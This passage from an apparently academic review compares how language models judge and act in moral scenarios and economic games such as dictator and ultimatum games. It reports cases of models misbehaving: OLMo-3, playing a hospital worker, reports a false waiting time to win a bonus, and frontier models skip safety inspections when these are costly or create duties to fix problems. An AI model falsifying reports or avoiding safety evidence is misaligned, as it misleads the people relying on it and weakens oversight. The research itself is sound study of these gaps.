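*Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) provides the most careful comparison of judging and acting. In one of its 248 scenarios, Dana works at a hospital and has to report the emergency room's average waiting time, which is 38 minutes. A figure below 30 would earn the hospital a bonus that pays for three jobs, including Dana's. One prompt says "You are Dana" and asks for a choice. Another gives the same facts in the third person and asks which option Dana should choose. Both prompts offer the same options, and the model receives them in separate conversations. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, consistently judged that Dana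 should report 38 minutes. When it played Dana, it reported 29 in 20 of 32 runs.

Every scenario also has a matching version without the temptation, which shows how much of the gap comes from changing the question alone. In 136 scenarios, OLMo-3 had a stable judgment and sometimes gave in to the pressure. In 19% of these, it usually chose the option it had judged to be wrong, compared with 10% for the matching versions.

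A finer measure uses the probability that the model assigns to the wrong option:

| | When acting | When judging | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| With temptation | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Without temptation | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.12 |

About two thirds of the gap therefore remains when there is nothing to gain. One likely reason is that the model reasons in writing before it judges but has to answer with a single letter when it plays. The judgments are also unstable, since rewording the judge question changed the model's preferred option in 30% of the scenarios.

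A test that compares the same model as player and judge in a money game needs a similar control. For example, the model could divide $100 between two strangers, with the wording and answer format otherwise unchanged. Any remaining gap between the two roles can't come from the model favoring its own payoff.

One group of scenarios resembles these games in setting favouritism towards one's own group against a fair allocation. In these scenarios the temptation widened the gap by 0.12, although only 24 of them were usable. The gap also varies by model. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had one, but Tulu 3, which a different organisation trained from the same base model, had no detectable gap. Whether a model acts on what it judges to be right therefore seems to depend at least partly on its later training.

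Without such controls, gaps between judging and acting look larger than they are. Reblitz-Richardson describes an earlier experiment by Strakhov and Claude (an AI co-author) in which 47.6% of 351 paired choices differed between judging and acting. That experiment took only one answer to each question, so some pairs would probably have differed even if both answers had been to the same question.

### Self-descriptions and principles

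After the pilot, Andric dropped the balanced option. Each of 24 models responded to 17 scenarios three times and had to choose A or B. In one, a friend has $100 and can keep it all or donate it all. In another, a stranger is drowning, and the choice is to wait for help or swim out. A third offers an anonymous split of $10, either $10 and $0 or $5 each. The models chose the altruistic option 65.6% of the time.

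The models also rated 15 statements about themselves from 1 to 7, such as a statement that promoting altruism is central to their role as assistants. The average was 5.65, which Andric converts to a percentage:

(5.65 − 1) / 6 = 77.5%

Andric concludes that models overestimate their own altruism by about 12 percentage points and calls this a "virtue signaling gap".

Subtracting one percentage from the other only makes sense if 77.5% means the same on both scales, and there is no reason to think it does. Answering every statement one point more selfishly lowers a model's score by 16.7 percentage points, which is more than the entire gap. The other percentage depends on how drastic the options are, since more models would presumably recommend donating $5 than $100. A model can sincerely hold that people should often make sacrifices to help others and still advise a friend not to give away everything.

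Comparisons within each scale avoid this problem. Mistral Nemo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet described themselves as about equally altruistic (78.5% and 80.7%), but Mistral Nemo chose the altruistic option in 47.9% of cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 85.4%. Across all 24 models, the correlation between self-description and choices was 0.36, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.66, so the data are compatible with anything from no relationship to a fairly strong one.

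The scenarios also told the model that it was advising a friend, so they tested the advice it gives. Models can recommend one split and play another, so these scores are weak evidence of what the models would do as dictators. Self-descriptions are also an unreliable standard for comparison, because a persona can change them without changing behaviour, and interventions on a model's internal activity can make its choices diverge from its stated reasons.

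Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, asked models about general principles instead. They put each of 23 yes-or-no questions to GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in ten paraphrases, then presented concrete scenarios in which the same principle was supposed to apply. Their main measure is the absolute difference between two probabilities:

D = |P(principle in context) − P(principle in general)|

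If a model endorses a principle in 90% of its general answers and follows it in 60% of the scenarios, D is 0.30. Gu and colleagues also report the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which gives more weight to departures from a principle that the model endorsed almost every time. With p as the general probability and q as the probability in context, it is

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

A drop from 90% to 60% and a drop from 60% to 30% both give a D of 0.30. The divergence is 0.31 for the drop from 90% but only 0.18 for the drop from 60%.

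For questions about equality and fairness, the average D was 0.20 for GPT-4.1 and 0.25 for Gemini. For questions about reciprocity, it was 0.62 and 0.29, respectively. Random variation could explain much of the fairness figures, because D can't be negative and chance differences raise its average. If a model favours a principle 70% of the time in both formats and answers ten times in each, the two percentages will still differ by about 16 points on average. GPT-4.1's reciprocity figure is too large for random variation alone to explain.

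Some of the paired questions also ask about different things. One pair asks whether people in general value looks over money when they choose a partner, and then has the model play a man called Peter who picks one of two women. A model could answer that people in general care more about looks and still have Peter choose the higher earner. Another pair asks whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and then whether a car should hit two people to save five. The second question doubles the number of victims, so a model can answer the two differently without contradicting itself.

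Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, also found substantial mismatches, using about 14,800 actions across 12 cultures and 11 social topics. But as Reblitz-Richardson notes, these "actions" are options the model endorses in the third person. Both sides of the comparison are therefore closer to judging than to playing.

### Condemning someone and still paying them

Gu and colleagues recommend starting a new conversation for each prompt, because a model that can see its earlier answers tends to stay consistent with them. Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, kept all the prompts in one conversation and still reported a conflict between the models' answers. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet first estimated how likely a man or a woman who had spoken to air traffic control was to be a pilot rather than a flight attendant.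 Both began by assuming that the pilot was more likely to be the man. After some unrelated questions, they read about "Person X", who knows that a man and a woman have both performed surgery and says that the man is more likely to be a doctor.

The models rated this statement from 1 to 7 for fairness, justness, accuracy and intelligence. The median human ratings in an earlier study were 3 to 4, while GPT-4o's median was 2 on every item and Claude's was 1. Vitali and Banaji call this hypocrisy because the models gave someone low ratings for the kind of reasoning they had just used.

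The charge is weaker than it seems, because the models' own beliefs imply that Person X is wrong. By Bayes' rule,

P(doctor | surgery) = P(surgery | doctor) × P(doctor) / [P(surgery | doctor) × P(doctor) + P(surgery | nurse) × P(nurse)]

Suppose the initial chance of being the doctor is 70% for the man and 30% for the woman, and that half of doctors and 5% of nurses perform surgery. Learning about the surgery should raise these chances to about 96% and 81%, so Person X is right. But if nurses never perform surgery, both chances rise to 100%, and the man is no more likely to be a doctor than the woman. In a companion experiment, the two models put the share of nurses who perform surgery at exactly zero in at least 99% of runs. Their final estimates were sometimes below 100%, which is not fully consistent with a share of zero, but their estimates of zero were still good grounds for calling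 the statement inaccurate.

A pilot study in the same paper is closer to a dictator game. The original version gave human participants up to 30 cents of real money to pass to Person X. Vitali and Banaji told the models that they had money to allocate, though they did not really have any. The average transfers were:

| | Person X says the man is more likely to be a doctor | Person X says both are equally likely |
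|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | $0.14 | $0.15 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | $0.00 | $0.15 |

GPT-4o thus condemned Person X but paid them almost the same amount as someone it had no reason to condemn. Fifteen cents is half of 30, the same share GPT-4o gives in an ordinary dictator game. Claude's low opinion of Person X did affect how much it paid.

These ratings don't show whether GPT-4o was inconsistent, because it rated a statement about doctors, not a division of money. Someone can find a remark sexist and still think the speaker should get half. Testing for a gap between player and judge would require asking GPT-4o how appropriate it is to give Person X nothing, 5 cents, or 15 cents. If it rated an even split with Person X highest, its transfer would match its judgment.

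It would help to ask Claude the same question. If Claude considers it right to withhold money from someone who makes such a remark, its transfer of zero is also consistent with its judgment. Its behaviour is evidence against a habit of always giving, because it withheld the money when it had a reason to. GPT-4o's steady 15 cents fits either a rule of equal division or a habit of giving the same amount regardless of the recipient.

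### Dividing goods as a participant

Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, used problems in which "half" is usually not an available answer. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro had to find the fairest way to distribute items that people value differently. Here is one of their examples, with three items and two people. The first person values the items at 45, 20 and 35, and the second at 35, 40 and 25:

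| Allocation | Value to first person | Value to second person | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third item to the first person, first item to the second, second item discarded | 35 | 35 | equal outcomes |
| First item to the first person, the rest to the second | 45 | 65 | best result for whoever has least |
| First and third items to the first person, second item to the second | 80 | 40 | largest total |

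Hosseini and Khanna took their main problems from Herreiner and Puppe's study of people and gave each problem to every model 100 times. People often chose the allocation with the most equal outcomes, but the models rarely did unless that allocation also left nobody preferring another person's share.

However, when GPT-4o and Claude could choose from a list of allocations instead of writing their own, they consistently picked the most equal one. The answer format therefore affects the judge's verdict even when the model has no stake. If the player has to write an amount while the judge picks from a list, that difference alone may explain some of the gap between them. The models also mostly maximised the total value unless they were explicitly told to be fair, and judge questions mention fairness far more often than player questions, nearly always compared with seldom.

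Hosseini and Khanna then made the model one of the recipients. This comes closer than the other studies to changing only the role, but the model was still told to choose the fairest allocation, so it was a judge with an interest in the result and not entirely a player. All four models answered differently in this role, while people's answers did not change significantly. The changes sometimes increased a model's own share and sometimes reduced it.

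Self-interest should increase the model's share throughout, and a helpful default should reduce it, so neither predicts these mixed results. The models may simply be reacting to the new wording. One could test this by changing the prompt just as much without giving the model a share, for instance by making it a friend of one of the recipients. Neither role involved real goods, so the lack of real stakes can't explain the difference between the roles.

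### Generous choices that don't carry over

A model's choices can be very consistent in one kind of task but predict little about its behaviour in another. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), seven models chose between pairs of outcomes involving religions, animals, countries and policies. A single ranking for each model and topic predicted new choices with an average accuracy of 94.4%. But these preferences did not work as incentives in the later behavioural experiments.

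Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, found a similar break with money. They gave Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B fifteen standard choice tasks, such as dividing tokens with another person or giving up money for an environmental cause. The same models then played three games with a partner whose strategy the prompt disclosed. Abels and colleagues described preferences in both settings with one formula, which in simplified notation is

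U = m[(1 − a)X + aY] − q|X − Y| + eE

X is the player's own money, Y the partner's and E the environmental outcome. The weights m, q and e measure how much the player cares about money, inequality and the environment. The number a is the share of the concern for money that goes to the partner, so a player with a = 0 is selfish and one with a = 0.5 values both players' money equally.

The weight on the partner's payoff, a, was about 0.5 for all three models in the choice tasks but close to zero in every game. This difference can change whether a player contributes in the public goods game, where each player receives 10 tokens per round and can contribute some of them for mutual benefit. Suppose a contributed token returns 0.4 tokens to the contributor and 0.9 to the partner. With a = 0.5, contributing a token is worth 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.65 and keeping it is worth 0.5, so the player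 contributes. With a = 0, contributing is worth 0.4 and keeping it is worth 1, so the player keeps it.

Abels and colleagues then used the preferences from the choice tasks to predict the final round of each game, when there are no later rounds to plan for. All three models earned more in every game than these preferences predicted. In the public goods game, Muse and Qwen took high payoffs and left their partners with little, although their preferences predicted a more even result.

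This gap is between two kinds of play, not quite between player and judge, because the fifteen tasks are choices too. The absence of real money can't explain it, since the tokens were imaginary in the games as well. Differences in context might explain it, because a partner who follows a published rule may seem less like a person with a claim to a fair share. Abels and colleagues also used only one description of each game. Still, the pattern fits Cook and colleagues' finding that models share when a situation looks like sharing and keep more when it looks like something else. A general habit of being obliging should have appeared in the games as well as in the choice tasks.

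The estimates may also help to explain why models' gifts change so easily with the wording. The weight on inequality, q, was close to zero in both settings. With a = 0.5 and q = 0, a dictator with $100 who gives g dollars gets a utility proportional to

0.5(100 − g) + 0.5g = 50

The result is the same for every gift from $0 to $100. These preferences give a model no reason to prefer an even split, so a fairness rule, a habit or a hint in the prompt could determine how much it gives.

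## Stakes, ownership and the other player

A model can't spend the money it keeps, so a researcher needs some reason to think it treats the money as worth having before calling its gifts generous.

### Does the model take more when it can?

Economists pay participants so that being generous costs them money. A researcher can imitate this by naming a sum in the prompt or by attaching a real resource to the model's answer, but nobody knows whether the model cares about either. Researchers can still test its behaviour. If a model takes the largest payoff when nobody else is affected but takes less when somebody else would benefit, its gift is at least a departure from what it would otherwise do.

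Tim Johnson and Nick Obradovich ran this test on several OpenAI models in a January 2023 paper. As an incentive, they offered the models tokens, the units in which OpenAI sells its models' services. Each model first chose its own payoff from a range, with no other player involved. It then played dictator games in which the recipient was another AI agent, the human experimenter or an anonymous charity. Only the most advanced model usually took the largest payoff in the first task, doing so in 92% of trials. This model was also the most generous dictator, sharing about as much as people share with each other.

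Without the first task, in which the model chooses its own payoff, the results for the weaker models would be easy to misread. Suppose a model picks a random whole number from 0 to 100 whenever it is asked for an amount. As a dictator, it gives away $50 on average and looks fair. But in the first task it takes the full $100 only about 1% of the time, which shows that its gifts are not evidence of fairness.

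Passing the test doesn't prove that tokens matter to a model. The biggest number on offer may simply be the obvious answer, just as half is the obvious answer to a question about sharing.

The most advanced model shared substantially less with the experimenter or the charity than with other AI agents. Similarly, Cook and colleagues found that two Mistral Small models gave less to the user than to an imaginary Player B. Both results fit poorly with the idea that models are helpful by default, and a charity also has a better claim to a gift than software does.

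### Playing for oneself and advising a human

Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, varied the stake, the owner of the money and the opponent in one experiment. Six models proposed divisions in an ultimatum game with a pie of $10, $100, $1,000 or $10,000. The model either played for itself or advised a human user, and the responder was either a human or another AI. With the four stakes, this makes 16 combinations. They first collected 100 answers per combination, then reduced this to 50 because the answers hardly varied. They gave the models no personas and started a new conversation each time.

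The prompts for a game against a human differ as follows:

| | Model as player | Model as adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | (none) | "I need your help with an economic problem" |
| The money | "You have $10 to distribute between yourself and a person" | "I have $10 to distribute between myself and someone else" |
| The question | "How much do you propose and why?" | "How much should I propose and why?" |

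Both prompts then explain that a rejection leaves everyone with nothing. They differ in more than ownership, because the adviser prompt also calls the game an economic problem, which may elicit textbook answers, and asks what the user *should* do.

In separate prompts, the models took the responder's side and named the lowest share that they would accept, or that the user should accept. The averages below are percentages of the pie, and the middle column is in percentage points:

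| Model | Average offer | Change in offer when the pie is ten times larger | Average minimum acceptable offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5 | not significant | 0.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2 | +5.7 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 33.1 | −5.1 | 16.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1 | −9.3 | 10.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3 | −5.5 | 46.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9 | −13.2 | 36.3 |

The two models that made hyper-fair offers on average are also the two smallest. Four of the six became less generous as the pie grew, a more regular pattern than Polachek and colleagues found in their ten models. But the size of the pie alone explains 37% of the variation in Llama 3.2's offers and less than 10% for each of the other five models.

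Krupka and Weber's formula predicts that a player who weighs money against a norm will offer less as the stakes rise. Keeping the whole pie instead of half gains the player $5 if the pie is $10 and $5,000 if it is $10,000, while the norm rating stays the same. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, multiplying every payoff by 1,000 doesn't change the best share. Neither formula can account for the behavior of Llama 3.2, which was giving away well over half to begin with and would have gained both money and approval by giving less.

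Llama 3.3 70B's offers changed most with ownership. In a regression that controls for the stake and for who is on each side, its estimated offer to another AI from a $10 pie was about 92% when it played for itself and about 20%, or 72 percentage points lower, when it advised a human. Its overall average of 44% resembles a human proposer's only because it falls between these extremes. Advising also lowered offers by 13 points for DeepSeek, 10 for GPT-5 mini and 5 for Llama 3.2. Gemma's and Mistral's offers did not change significantly.

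These effects look different once the opponents are separated. Araujo and Uhlig's most detailed regression implies the following offers, averaged over the stakes:

| Model | Playing an AI | Playing a human | Advising against an AI | Advising against a human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7 | 18 | 1 | 4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 28 | 20 | 43 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 30 | 50 | 10 | 48 |
| Mistral 7B | 52 | 67 | 62 | 62 |
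| Llama 3.3 70B | 97 | 73 | 3 | 18 |

(Llama 3.3's 97% covers only three stakes, and Llama 3.2 has too many gaps for a comparable row.)

DeepSeek offers a human about half whether the money is its own or the user's, as a learned norm predicts. Its own offers differ from those it recommends to a user only when the other player is an AI. Gemma advises a user to give an AI more than Gemma itself would give, and to give a human almost nothing. These two large changes cancel out, so Gemma seemed unaffected by ownership.

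As players, most of the models offered more to a human than to an AI, the reverse of what Johnson and Obradovich found. The results may differ because the games were different. A model might offer a human more in the ultimatum game out of caution, since only in that game can the other player reject the offer.

### A gift of everything

Llama 3.3's answers as a player are stranger than its averages suggest. If it gave the same answer every time at a given stake, the regression and payoffs that Araujo and Uhlig report imply that it offered a human 90% of $10, all of $100, all of $1,000 and none of $10,000.

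A proposer who offers the whole pie ends up with nothing, just as if the offer had been rejected. Neither a fairness rule nor an obliging manner should make a proposer switch from offering all of it to offering none when the pie grows from $1,000 to $10,000.

The reply format may partly explain this. Models had to fill in one amount to "keep" and another to "distribute", and the prompt also describes the whole pie as money "to distribute". A model that entered the whole pie under "distribute" would appear to give everything away. But the adviser prompt uses the same word, so the format can't explain the whole difference between playing and advising. Llama 3.3's 92% is poor evidence of generosity until someone asks the model how much each player ends up with, which would show whether it interpreted its own offer correctly.

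### Demanding less for the user

As responders in the ultimatum game, most models accept low offers. GPT-5 mini's minimum averages 0.2%, close to the game-theory prediction, while Mistral's is usually about half. Llama 3.2's minimum is also about half, but it accepts almost any offer when playing for itself against another AI.

Five of the six models advised users to accept less than the models themselves would demand. The difference was 11 points for DeepSeek, 10 for Llama 3.3 and 3 or less for Mistral, Gemma and GPT-5 mini. The sixth, Llama 3.2, advised users to demand 30 points more than it would.

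The results fit better with the idea that the adviser prompt elicits more textbook economics. In theory, the user earns most by offering little and accepting any offer, and most of the models' advice moves in that direction in at least one of the two roles. The helpful default doesn't predict these results, because a model that gives way out of habit should be especially quick to accept a bad offer when the loss is its own.

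The effect of stakes on minimum acceptable offers varied by model, as it did for offers. DeepSeek and Gemma accepted a smaller share when the pie was larger. When Llama 3.3 played another AI, its minimum rose from roughly 2% of $10 to about half of $10,000, even though rejecting the same share of a larger pie means giving up more money.

### Fear of rejection and forgone payoffs

Araujo and Uhlig sort the models' written reasons into three kinds. The "game theorist" proposes the minimum, arguing that a rational responder accepts any positive sum. GPT-5 mini, for instance, wrote that "offering 1% maximizes our return". The "social norm follower" proposes an equal split and appeals to equity. The "helpful assistant" gives away more than half.

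The helpful assistant's answers are mostly about risk. They treat rejection as the main danger and a larger offer as safer, because the proposer can't know what the responder will accept. Fairness usually comes up as a way of getting the offer accepted. Some of these answers also misuse game theory, calling the game zero-sum or describing a very generous split as a Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing strategy alone).

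In one example, Mistral advised a user to keep $1 and offer $9 to an AI. If the AI is certain to accept $9, the user earns $1. An even split earns an average of $5 multiplied by the chance of acceptance, so the $9 offer is better only if the AI would accept an even split less than 20% of the time. Mistral's own minimum as a responder is about half, so it is advising the user to give up $4 to avoid a rejection that it probably wouldn't make itself.

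To measure what such caution costs, Araujo and Uhlig compare each proposer's earnings with the most it could have earned. If the responder accepts any share of at least t, the proposer can earn 100 − t. An accepted offer of s earns 100 − s, and an offer below t earns nothing. The forgone payoff is

(maximum − actual earnings) / maximum

For human responders, they assume that the minimum acceptable offer, t, is 25%, so a proposer can keep at most 75%. A proposer who offers an even split forgoes (75 − 50)/75, or 33%, of that maximum. One who offers 90% forgoes 87%, and one who offers 20% forgoes all of it because the offer is below t. For AI responders, t is the model's own average minimum in the matching situation.

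By this measure, models playing for themselves against an AI gave up between 8% (GPT-5 mini) and 96% (Llama 3.3) of the maximum. Against a human, the loss rose to 60% for GPT-5 mini, 65% for Mistral, 77% for Llama 3.2 and 80% for Gemma. Araujo and Uhlig suggest that alignment training may have made the models too accommodating towards people.

That explanation could hold for Mistral and Llama 3.2, which offered humans far more than half, but not for GPT-5 mini and Gemma. Those two offered humans 18% and 20% on average, so most of their loss comes from offers below the assumed threshold.

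The 25% threshold is also too sharp, because real responders differ in what they accept. Under the mix of responders that Fehr and Schmidt assume, a selfish proposer does best by offering a third, which earns $60 on average. An even split earns $50, which is 17% less than the best offer, compared with 33% less under the single threshold. An offer of $20 earns $24 on average, because 30% of responders accept it, so the proposer loses 60% instead of everything. The threshold may also be too low when the proposer is an AI. Niszczota and Antoniou cite an experiment by Dvorak and colleagues (2025) in which people raised the minimum they would accept when a language model made the offer.

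The measure is even more fragile when GPT-5 mini advises a user who is playing against an AI. The model forgoes 96%, although its average offer and its own average minimum are both just under 1% of the pie. At that level, a difference of a fraction of a percentage point determines whether an offer counts as near-perfect or as a total loss.

### The adviser between player and judge

An adviser has no money at stake, like a judge, but must settle on one action, like a player. Unlike either of them, it answers to a user, who may have asked how to earn the most. An adviser who says "offer 10%" therefore need not disagree with a judge who says that half is fair, which makes advice a poor substitute for a norm rating.

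The difference between play and advice also doesn't cleanly separate the two hypotheses. Lower offers in the adviser role could come from loyalty to the user, as the helpful default predicts, or from the words "economic problem". It would be useful to add a prompt in which the user is the recipient, such as "Somebody else has $10 to divide with me. How much should they give me?" A model that favors its user would recommend a small gift when the user is the dictator and a large one when the user is the recipient, while a model that applies a rule of equal division would recommend $5 both times.

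In people, having a stake can affect the judgment itself. *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* (Spiekermann, 2013) describes an experiment by James Konow in which pairs of participants stuffed the same number of envelopes at different, arbitrary rates of pay. One of the two then divided their joint earnings and kept 59% on average. The same person then divided the earnings of two strangers in the same position, with nothing to gain, and still gave more to the one paid at the higher rate. People who divided only the strangers' money split it evenly. Some of those who had first divided their own earnings had apparently persuaded themselves that the better-paid worker deserved more.

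Models could be tested for the same effect by putting the two divisions in one conversation in one condition and in separate conversations in another. Araujo and Uhlig used separate conversations, so neither division could influence the other, and their comparison of roles is cleaner in this respect than Konow's.

Araujo and Uhlig's choice of models limits how far their results apply. Five of the six were small enough to run on a notebook computer, and the only commercial one is a reduced version of GPT-5. They capped answers at 200 tokens (2,000 for DeepSeek), which leaves little room to work out what a responder would accept. They also discarded incomplete answers and answers whose two amounts didn't add up to the pie. The losses were uneven, with 1,600 usable proposer answers left for Gemma and 1,200 for Llama 3.2. If answers were discarded more often when a model reasoned at length or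 misunderstood the task, the remaining answers make the models look more consistent than they are.

### Choosing not to know

All of these games tell the player what the other side will receive. Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, let dictators avoid finding out. The dictator chooses between A and B, and there are two possible sets of payoffs:

| | Interests conflict (dictator / recipient) | Interests agree (dictator / recipient) |
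|---|---|---|
| A | $6 / $1 | $6 / $5 |
| B | $5 / $5 | $5 / $1 |

In the ordinary version, dictators know that interests conflict, and 74% gave up a dollar to choose B. In the hidden version, the two sets of payoffs are equally likely. Dictators see their own payoffs and can click a button to see the recipient's for free. Spiekermann reports that 44% did not click, and that 86% of these chose A, compared with 25% of those who clicked and found a conflict.

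Inequality aversion can't explain this. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, A is worth 6 − 5β to the dictator when interests conflict, and B is worth 5, so the dictator prefers B if β is above 0.2. In the hidden version, taking A without looking is worth 6 − 3β on average. Looking, and then choosing B only if there is a conflict, is worth 5.5 − 0.5β. Looking is also better if β is above 0.2, so everyone who would choose B in the ordinary version should click to look. But 74% chose B in the ordinary version, and only 56% clicked in the hidden one. Dana and colleagues conclude that many people behave fairly mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to others or to themselves.

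The result has held up, though its size varies. In *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, Grossman and Hua (2025) found that the share of participants who stayed ignorant ranged from 16% to 73% across 14 later studies and was 45% in the pooled data. Fewer stayed ignorant when ignorance was no longer the default or when the two decisions appeared on separate screens. Not all of this ignorance is an excuse for selfishness. In *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making*, 20.4% of participants chose not to look when they had no money at stake, nearly as many as the 22.5% who chose not to when dividing money between themselves and a charity.

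In Hua's registered experiment, a language model plays this game. Hua predicts that the model won't avoid the information to give itself an excuse, since it presumably has no self-image to protect. A placebo version, in which all the payoffs go to the chooser, measures how often the model leaves the hidden payoffs unseen for reasons unrelated to morality. Hua will count not looking as an excuse only if the model looks less often than in the placebo version and chooses the selfish option more often when the payoffs are hidden than when they are visible. Each difference must be at least 10 percentage points.

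The model also receives one of six instructions on how to choose, such as to maximise its payoff, follow widely accepted norms or expect outside observers to judge the decision. None mentions whether to look. Hua starts with 40 runs per combination and adds 40 more if a difference reaches 10 points or the pattern is unclear. If a model looks about half the time, chance alone would make two sets of 40 runs differ by 10 points or more over a third of the time, and two sets of 80 about one time in five. The criterion is more reliable if the model nearly always looks.

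Human raters will judge the same choices. The February 2026 plan predicts in one passage that they will blame a selfish choice less if the chooser didn't look, but its formal hypothesis is that they will blame it more. In March, Hua added an experiment with human dictators, including versions in which fairness costs more or selfishness does more harm. No results have been published. Hua's registry entry, last updated in April, lists the study as in development, with an end date of 31 December 2026.

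*Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) provides the closest published evidence, though it tests a different kind of decision. Models decide whether to inspect safety evidence before launching a product such as a medical or fraud-detection system. A successful launch earns 100 points, a failed launch loses 150 and a cancellation earns nothing. When inspection deducted no points and created no duties, GPT-5.5, o3, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all inspected every time. When it deducted 60 points, their inspection rates fell to 33%, 18%, 72% and 32%, respectively.

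Skipping an expensive inspection can be a sensible choice rather than an excuse. If every hidden problem leads to a failure, inspecting saves 150 points each time there is one. If the chance of a problem is 10%, inspecting saves 15 points on average, which is less than the 60 it costs. At 70%, it saves 105 points on average, so it is worth the cost.

To test for avoidance more directly, Tafveez told the models that finding a problem would oblige them to fix it. When inspection was free, this duty alone reduced o3's inspection rate to 86% and Sonnet's to 96%, while the other two models still inspected every time. o3's rate fell to 40% when the project might also be delayed or cancelled. The threat to the payoff deterred o3 much more than the duty did.

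These results suggest that models will usually look when looking is free, as Hua predicts. But inspecting a product can save the model 150 points, so self-interest alone could explain why it looks. In the hidden-information game, looking never raises the dictator's own payoff, and a dictator who looks and then acts fairly earns a dollar less.

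## Personas and prompt wording

Researchers can also change the model's persona or the wording of the prompt without changing the game. Some studies add a trait word, as in "You are a selfish decision maker". Some invent a person, such as a married 43-year-old with a high-school education. Others only reword the prompt, for example by replacing "split" with "distribute". A trait word ought to change how much the model gives. An invented person ought to change it only as much as such people differ in their own giving, and a neutral rewording shouldn't change it.

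### Five characters for GPT-3.5

An early test of trait descriptions is that of Phelps and Russell (2024), in *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation*. They gave GPT-3.5 one of five kinds of character, with three descriptions of each kind, and had it play a dictator game presented as an investment decision. They scored each choice from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more cooperative choices:

| Character | One of the three descriptions | Average score |
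|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | a "selfless philanthropist" | 0.44 |
| Cooperative | a "diplomatic negotiator" | 0.38 |
| Control | a "helpful assistant" | 0.18 |
| Selfish | a "shrewd businessperson" | 0.05 |
| Competitive | a "ruthless equities trader" | 0.03 |

Phelps and Russell also randomly varied details that shouldn't matter, such as capitalization, the partner's pronoun and the order of the options, so the differences don't depend on a single phrasing. But the prompt told the model to make decisions "consistent with the role outlined earlier", which makes the experiment partly a test of whether GPT-3.5 follows instructions.

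The altruist personas were less generous than their descriptions implied. At least half of their scores were exactly 0.5, which appears to mean an even split. A selfless philanthropist has no obvious reason to stop at half, so the scores seem to reflect a learned norm more than generosity.

The control score is surprisingly low, given that GPT-3.5 Turbo gave exactly half whenever Henry described no character or recipient. One likely reason is that Phelps and Russell stated in their prompt that the object was to earn money for oneself. If so, one sentence about the game's purpose can greatly change a model's apparent default.

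### Invented people

In *Can Machines Think Like Humans?*, Ma (2024) used invented characters on a much larger scale. Each of ten models played 10,000 dictator games, and Ma later added the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 70B as a check. Every game had a new character with a random age, gender, education, marital status, race, income, Hispanic status, occupation and industry. The character also had one of the 16 Myers-Briggs personality types, which are four-letter codes for preferences such as introversion or extraversion.

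Ma also varied the situation. The recipient was a friend, a stranger, or a stranger the dictator would meet afterwards. Both players started with the same amount, and the dictator received an extra stake of $10 to $100. In half of the designs, the dictator could only give from the stake. In the other half, the dictator could also take from the recipient. For example, if both start with $100 and the dictator receives another $100, taking $20 leaves the recipient with $80 and the dictator with $220.

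The human benchmark has two parts. One is the distribution of gifts in Engel's meta-analysis, where 36% of people gave nothing, 17% gave half and 5% gave everything. Most of the models instead clustered at nothing and half, with little in between, even though the characters differed in every game. The other part is a list of factors that make people more or less generous. Ma counted a match when a factor had a statistically significant effect on a model in the same direction as in people. Grouping the counts for all eleven models gives:

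| What varied | Factors | Matches |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics | age, education, gender, marital status | 14 of 44 (32%) |
| Personality type | the four Myers-Briggs letters | 24 of 44 (55%) |
| Situation | friend, later meeting, taking allowed, stake | 30 of 44 (68%) |

The models' giving thus changed in the same direction as people's more often when the situation changed than when the persona did. This was clearest for GPT-4o. No demographic or personality factor significantly affected its gifts, even though Ma had more than 9,500 usable games, but it gave more to a stranger it would meet later and less when it could also take from the recipient. Ma concludes that assigning a human-like identity does not produce human-like behaviour. Cook and colleagues also found that personas had only limited effects.

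Llama 3.1 405B did best among the original ten models, with 10 matches. Ma counts matches out of 14 factors, but the highest possible score was 12, because human studies disagree about the effects of income and temperature has no human equivalent. Phi-3 3.8B had no matches and Qwen2.5 7B had one. These two often got the payoff arithmetic wrong, which left only 773 and 535 usable games, so their low scores may partly reflect a lack of data. Matches don't measure the size of an effect, so a model that exaggerates a human difference tenfold still gets a match.

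GPT-4o's insensitivity to demographic details is not necessarily a defect. Ma suggests that developers' efforts to remove stereotypes may have made models respond less to such details. A model that gives less whenever the prompt calls it a man would match the human studies better, but few developers would want one. GPT-4o did little better when Ma asked the models to predict what such a person would give, matching the human studies on only 4 factors, so its poor match was not simply a failure to role-play.

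### Rewordings that should change nothing

To find out how much wording alone matters, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (*Benevolent Dictators?*, 2025) wrote ten neutral versions of a request to divide $10 and gave each version to eight models ten times. They also varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation. One was empty, three were very short, such as "You are a helpful assistant.", and four were long prompts that companies reportedly use in their own products.

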